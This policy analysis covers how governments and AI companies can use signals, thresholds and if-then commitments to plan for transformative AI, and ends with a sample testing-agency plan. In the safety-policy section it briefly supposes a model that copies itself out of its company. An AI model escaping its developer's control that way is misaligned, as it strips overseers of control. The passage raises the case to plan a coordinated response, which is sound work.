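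Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck (1994) give a numerical example of a similar choice in *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773 on average in today's money. Waiting is worth $173 more because the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell.

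The firm learns the answer on a known date and can still build a profitable factory afterwards. A planner preparing for AI can't count on a known date or on having enough time to act after it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety programme costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of damage if AI arrives early, which has a 40% chance. Starting now gains $2 million on average. If the planner waits for a reliable signal of early arrival, and it always comes in time, the planner pays for the programme only when it is needed and gains $8 million on average. If the signal always comes too late, waiting gains nothing. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of a timely signal is above 25%.

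For a programme that costs $4 million and prevents the same damage, that chance would have to be above 77%. Planners should rarely delay cheap measures, because delay saves little money and risks losing the whole benefit.

Arrow and Fisher's argument can also favour acting early, because waiting keeps choices open only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. For example, if somebody steals a model's weights while a company is still considering better security, the company can't undo the theft.

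### Comparing lead time with warning time

If a measure's lead time is longer than the warning time, the planner must start it before the signal appears.

The SAFE AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, shows how demanding this rule is. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. The table shows when they would start if Congress waited for a signal. The last column includes an assumed year after the signal for Congress to pass the bill, making the full lead time 30 months.

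| Warning time | Congress passes the bill on the day of the signal | Congress passes it a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Measures start 12 months after the event | 24 months after the event |
| 18 months | On the day of the event | 12 months after the event |
| 36 months | 18 months before the event | 6 months before the event |

Only a 36-month warning leaves any time to spare. The last column is closer to how legislatures work. The bill's sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), and about two weeks later they had only a discussion draft. Even if the bill became law at the start of 2027, its main measures would begin in mid-2028. The sample distribution built earlier gives about a one-in-four chance that TED-AI will have arrived by then.

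A signal for revising the plan could realistically give six months' warning. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that the company's model Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. An official who waited until AI was leading the research would then have about six months before people were hardly needed. A less advanced milestone would give more warning but also more false alarms, because progress might stall after it.

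Planners can often shorten the lead time they need after a signal by doing some of the work beforehand. Suppose the 18 months consist of 14 months to hire staff, write rules and prepare a testing site, and four months to bring the rules into force. If the agency does the first 14 months' work now, it can respond in time when a signal gives only six months' warning. The agency would be paying to keep the option of a fast response, and the preparation may turn out to be unnecessary.

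The same approach works for jobs. A labour ministry can wait for job losses before it pays out money, but it has to build the payment system beforehand.

### Adaptive pathways

People who manage rivers and coasts have to decide how high to build flood defences without knowing how far the sea will rise. Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out a method for planning a sequence of actions in such cases, and tested it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. An AI testing agency could use it as follows:

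1. **Choose the first actions.** The agency has specialists check the work of AI systems by hand. It avoids commitments that would rule out other approaches later, such as a ten-year contract for one kind of test.
2. **Find the point at which each action stops being enough.** Planners first describe this as a condition, such as a certain rise in sea level, and then estimate when it could occur in different futures. The agency decides that checking by hand will fail once AI can complete projects that take a person a year, or about 50 working weeks.
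3. **List the actions that could come next.** The agency would replace hand checks with automated monitoring, which takes 18 months to build.
4. **Choose signals and thresholds.** Each threshold must come early enough for the next action to be ready before the current one fails.
5. **Prepare the next actions**, then watch the signals and revise the plan.

Planners often go wrong at the fourth step by setting the threshold at the point of failure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, AI will reach 50 weeks in about 20 months. The monitoring takes 18 months to build, during which the length will double five times. To have it ready by 50 weeks, the agency must start building when the length reaches 50 ÷ 2⁵, or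 about 1.6 weeks, which is little more than two months away.

The reading could also be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times behind METR's measurements. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true length is now 2.3 weeks, the agency should have started two months ago, whereas if it is 0.43 weeks, the agency has more than six months to spare. The agency should start now because building the checks too early does less harm than having no working checks.

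### If-then commitments

AI companies' safety policies have a similar structure. A company promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, then it will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Mengesha describes policies of this kind at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They match the parts of a pathway:

| Part of a pathway | In a company's safety policy |
|---|---|
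| First action | The safeguards the company uses now |
| Signal | Results of tests for dangerous abilities |
| Threshold | A defined level of ability, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" |
| Prepared next action | Stronger security or tighter limits on use |
| Response if the next action isn't ready | Halt, or don't release the model |

Each commitment covers only the company that makes it and deals with only one kind of danger. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself further. No policy sets out who should do what in that case, so cloud providers, governments and rival companies would have to work it out during the crisis.

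A company can also rewrite its own commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. This change may well have been an improvement. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and the July version of the policy has a threshold for such a speed-up. But an official who had built a plan around the old threshold would have had to revise it. Outsiders should therefore write down the threshold they are relying on, and not just refer to the company's policy.

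Mengesha also points out that Anthropic has proposed letting a company lower its required safeguards if another developer crosses the same threshold without them. This would keep a careful company from falling behind a careless one. But it would make the commitment weakest when several companies are racing, which is when the safeguards matter most.

### Choosing signals for AI

A signal is useful when people with different forecasts expect it to behave differently. Sarma and colleagues link each of their indicators to a dispute between forecasters. The automation of AI research bears on how fast AI could improve itself, and compute investment bears on whether larger systems will keep getting better. Productivity and adoption bear on how quickly AI will change the economy. Sarma and colleagues also suggest tracking AI's reasoning on unfamiliar problems and its performance on tasks that matter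 for national security.

The table covers four signals. The first two thresholds are Sarma and colleagues' examples of results that should make people question forecasts of late arrival, and the other two are illustrative.

| Signal | Reading in late 2026 | Threshold | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research automated | High but disputed | Above 50% | Earlier dates for SAR; emergency measures begin |
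| Length of tasks completed | About a working week | Multiweek software projects | Earlier dates for SAR; the next measure with a long lead time begins |
| Compute spending | Up to $740 billion planned for 2026 by four large firms | Planned spending falls by a quarter | Later dates for TED-AI; money moves to slow-building work |
| Economic effects | Some office jobs missing, cause disputed | Two quarters of falling employment in exposed jobs | Retraining and benefits begin; security plans stay the same |

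A plan needs at least one signal that could point to later arrival, such as a fall in compute spending. If every signal can only move the estimated date earlier, the planner will keep shifting towards urgent work even if the evidence as a whole does not support it.

The first two thresholds also need exact definitions. AI agents were already doing about three-quarters of OpenAI's research in August 2026, measured by working time, but in November they completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI is therefore above the 50% threshold by the first measure but not the second. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and was uncertain, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

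The threshold for task length has the same problem. At the current rate, AI would reach three working weeks on METR's broad set of tasks in about six months. But Redwood Research found much longer horizons on programming tasks that are easy to check, so AI has probably already passed the threshold on those tasks. The planner should apply the threshold to the kind of work the plan depends on. For SAR, that includes research tasks that require judgement.

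### How signals fail

#### The evidence arrives late

Outsiders can fail to recognise a signal when it appears, as Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research shows. According to Cotra, the company's July 2026 policy treats AI as dramatically accelerating progress when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when the automation of research is a plausible cause.

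People then gave four different accounts of whether Anthropic was there:

| Source | Published | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | August 2026 | AI speeds up research, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| Anthropic's filing for its share sale | Early November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's review of the risk report | 5 November | Models from 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already |
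| Cotra | 6 November | Progress appears to have crossed the threshold |

METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, so crossing the threshold was not an emergency in itself. An early warning is useful because it gives people time to prepare, but outsiders did not learn that the threshold might have been crossed until 16 weeks after the date of the models. If the warning time had been six months, more than 60% of it would already have passed.

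The delay has several causes. Brinsa notes that a model can be helping to build its successor while the public still knows only about the previous generation. Independent test results also take time to publish. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, but they were not published until 9 November. Even then, a company may redact the reasons for a conclusion, as Anthropic did with most of METR's best evidence.

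Officials can reduce the delay by asking companies to report when each new model becomes available to most of their staff. METR used this date to put released and unreleased models on the same timeline. External auditors may also help. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire such auditors. Sarma and colleagues think companies are best placed to monitor the automation of their own research, but a company may not want to publish figures that invite regulation if its competitors don't publish theirs. Sarma and colleagues suggest a common standard, agreed by the industry or arranged by governments.

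#### The tests stop working

A test can stop measuring progress just when its results matter most. The Decoder reported that when METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. METR described measurements in that range as unstable and stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to reveal further progress. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction.

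METR's update of 20 November was partly a response to this problem. In it, Kinniment and colleagues warned that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks, which are longer and more open-ended. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

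These results are good evidence that AI's judgement lags behind its coding, but weaker evidence of how fast the gap is closing. A doubling time can't be calculated from a scale with a few broad levels, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check. A planner who depends on SAR therefore has precise data on easily checked tasks but only rough data on judgement.

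New measurements can also be missing. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may take some time to measure a new model, or may skip it, because it has limited capacity. Planners should not take a gap in the data as reassurance. If a test has saturated or nobody has run it, the plan should call for a new test and, in the meantime, for precautions that need few resources.

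#### People have reasons to distort the results

Once a score has consequences, people have a reason to influence it. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of one of its models to a public ranking and released a different one. Companies seeking customers want high scores, but a company that would face costly restrictions above a threshold has a reason to keep its score low. Mistakes can also distort results. METR found that when Anthropic summarised its staff survey in early 2026, it counted one missing answer as a negative one. Planners should prefer tests designed and run by someone other than the developer.

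#### Nobody acts

AI systems have passed professional examinations, mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and gained users very quickly. Sarma and colleagues observe that policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. Each one also looked less impressive once it became familiar, which made it easy to wait for the next one.

Mengesha warns that without steady funding and skilled staff, monitoring also declines into occasional check-ins that provide neither early warning nor usable information. An agency that assigns each signal to a named person can at least tell when this has happened.

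### Should signals trigger action automatically?

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing a plan, but advise against tripwires that automatically set off a response. They argue that the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute what it means when AI crosses it, and that the best response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold supports the first two points.

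The same history is also an argument for binding triggers. If people ignored earlier milestones because they were free to, triggers that leave them free again are unlikely to work better. A commitment made beforehand is also harder to argue away when AI crosses a threshold. The pressure to reinterpret the threshold is greatest then, because a company may have a valuable model ready and a competitor close behind.

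Binding commitments also help other people plan. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could prevent a shared climate disaster by contributing enough money. When they didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha argues that AI developers face a similar problem, because they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and can't see how the others would respond. Mengesha proposes a registry of planned responses, where each organisation could also post a bond that it would forfeit if the trigger occurred and it failed to act.

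But a badly chosen trigger has costs in both directions. False alarms damage trust and create pressure to weaken the rules, while missed alarms allow harm to build up. How many signals a plan requires before acting affects the balance. Suppose a plan has three signals, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real danger, and their errors are independent:

| The plan acts when | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a real danger |
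|---|---|---|
| Any one signal crosses its threshold | 49% | 1% |
| At least two do | 10% | 10% |
| All three do | 1% | 49% |

One signal is enough to justify a reversible step that takes few resources, because a false alarm would do little harm. A step that takes many resources should usually require two signals. Much of the best evidence comes from one company, so the signals' errors are not independent, and a second signal adds less protection than the table suggests.

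The two positions are compatible if a trigger binds people to a process as well as to small precautions. When AI crosses a threshold, the agency could automatically test the newest model and hold a review within 14 days. It could also have a default response that takes effect unless a named official explains in writing why it should not. The official would keep the discretion that Sarma and colleagues want to protect, but could not ignore the signal unnoticed. Stronger automatic rules make sense for irreversible harms, such as the theft of model weights, if the threshold is clear enough for an outsider to check.

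### A sample one-page plan

This illustrative plan is for the government testing agency, which divided its budget 40/40/20 between measures ready within a year, within five years and later. The plan is meant to enable the agency to test any leading AI system before a company relies on it to do research. It takes effect on 4 January 2027.

**First actions**

| Deadline | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|
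| 29 January 2027 | Sign contracts with outside testers and start building automated monitoring | Head of operations |
| 31 March 2027 | Agree with companies how soon they will report new internal models | General counsel |
| 30 June 2027 | Finish draft rules, so that only the final four months of work remain | Head of policy |
| 30 September 2027 | Rehearse the emergency plan with companies and other agencies | Deputy director |

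**Signals**

| Signal | Owner and interval | Threshold | Automatic step | Decision within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research automated | Chief scientist, monthly | At any leading company, AI completes over half of day-long research tasks without help | Test that company's newest model | Activate the emergency plan? |
| Task length | Head of testing, monthly | Four working weeks on METR's tasks | Check all signals every two weeks | Hire more outside testers? |
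| Compute spending | Chief economist, quarterly | The largest firms cut planned spending by a quarter | Recalculate the forecast | Move money to slow-building work? |
| Employment | Chief economist, quarterly | Two quarters of decline in exposed office jobs | Notify the labour ministry | None |
| Missing data | Deputy director, monthly | No usable reading of a signal for two reporting periods | Take that signal's automatic step | Pay for a new test? |

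**Reviews**

| Interval | Task | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Every quarter, from 31 March 2027 | Update the forecast and recalculate each threshold from the latest lead times | Chief scientist |
| Every six months, from 30 June 2027 | Review the whole plan, including whether the signals still work | Director |
| 31 December 2027 | Decide whether to change the 40/40/20 split | Director |

The plan includes monthly and quarterly checks because Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. The final review is for the case where little happens. If TED-AI has not arrived by the end of 2027 and nothing else has changed the forecast, the chance of its arriving by the end of 2030 falls from 39% to 21%. The director could then move part of the budget for quick measures to permanent staff and laboratories.
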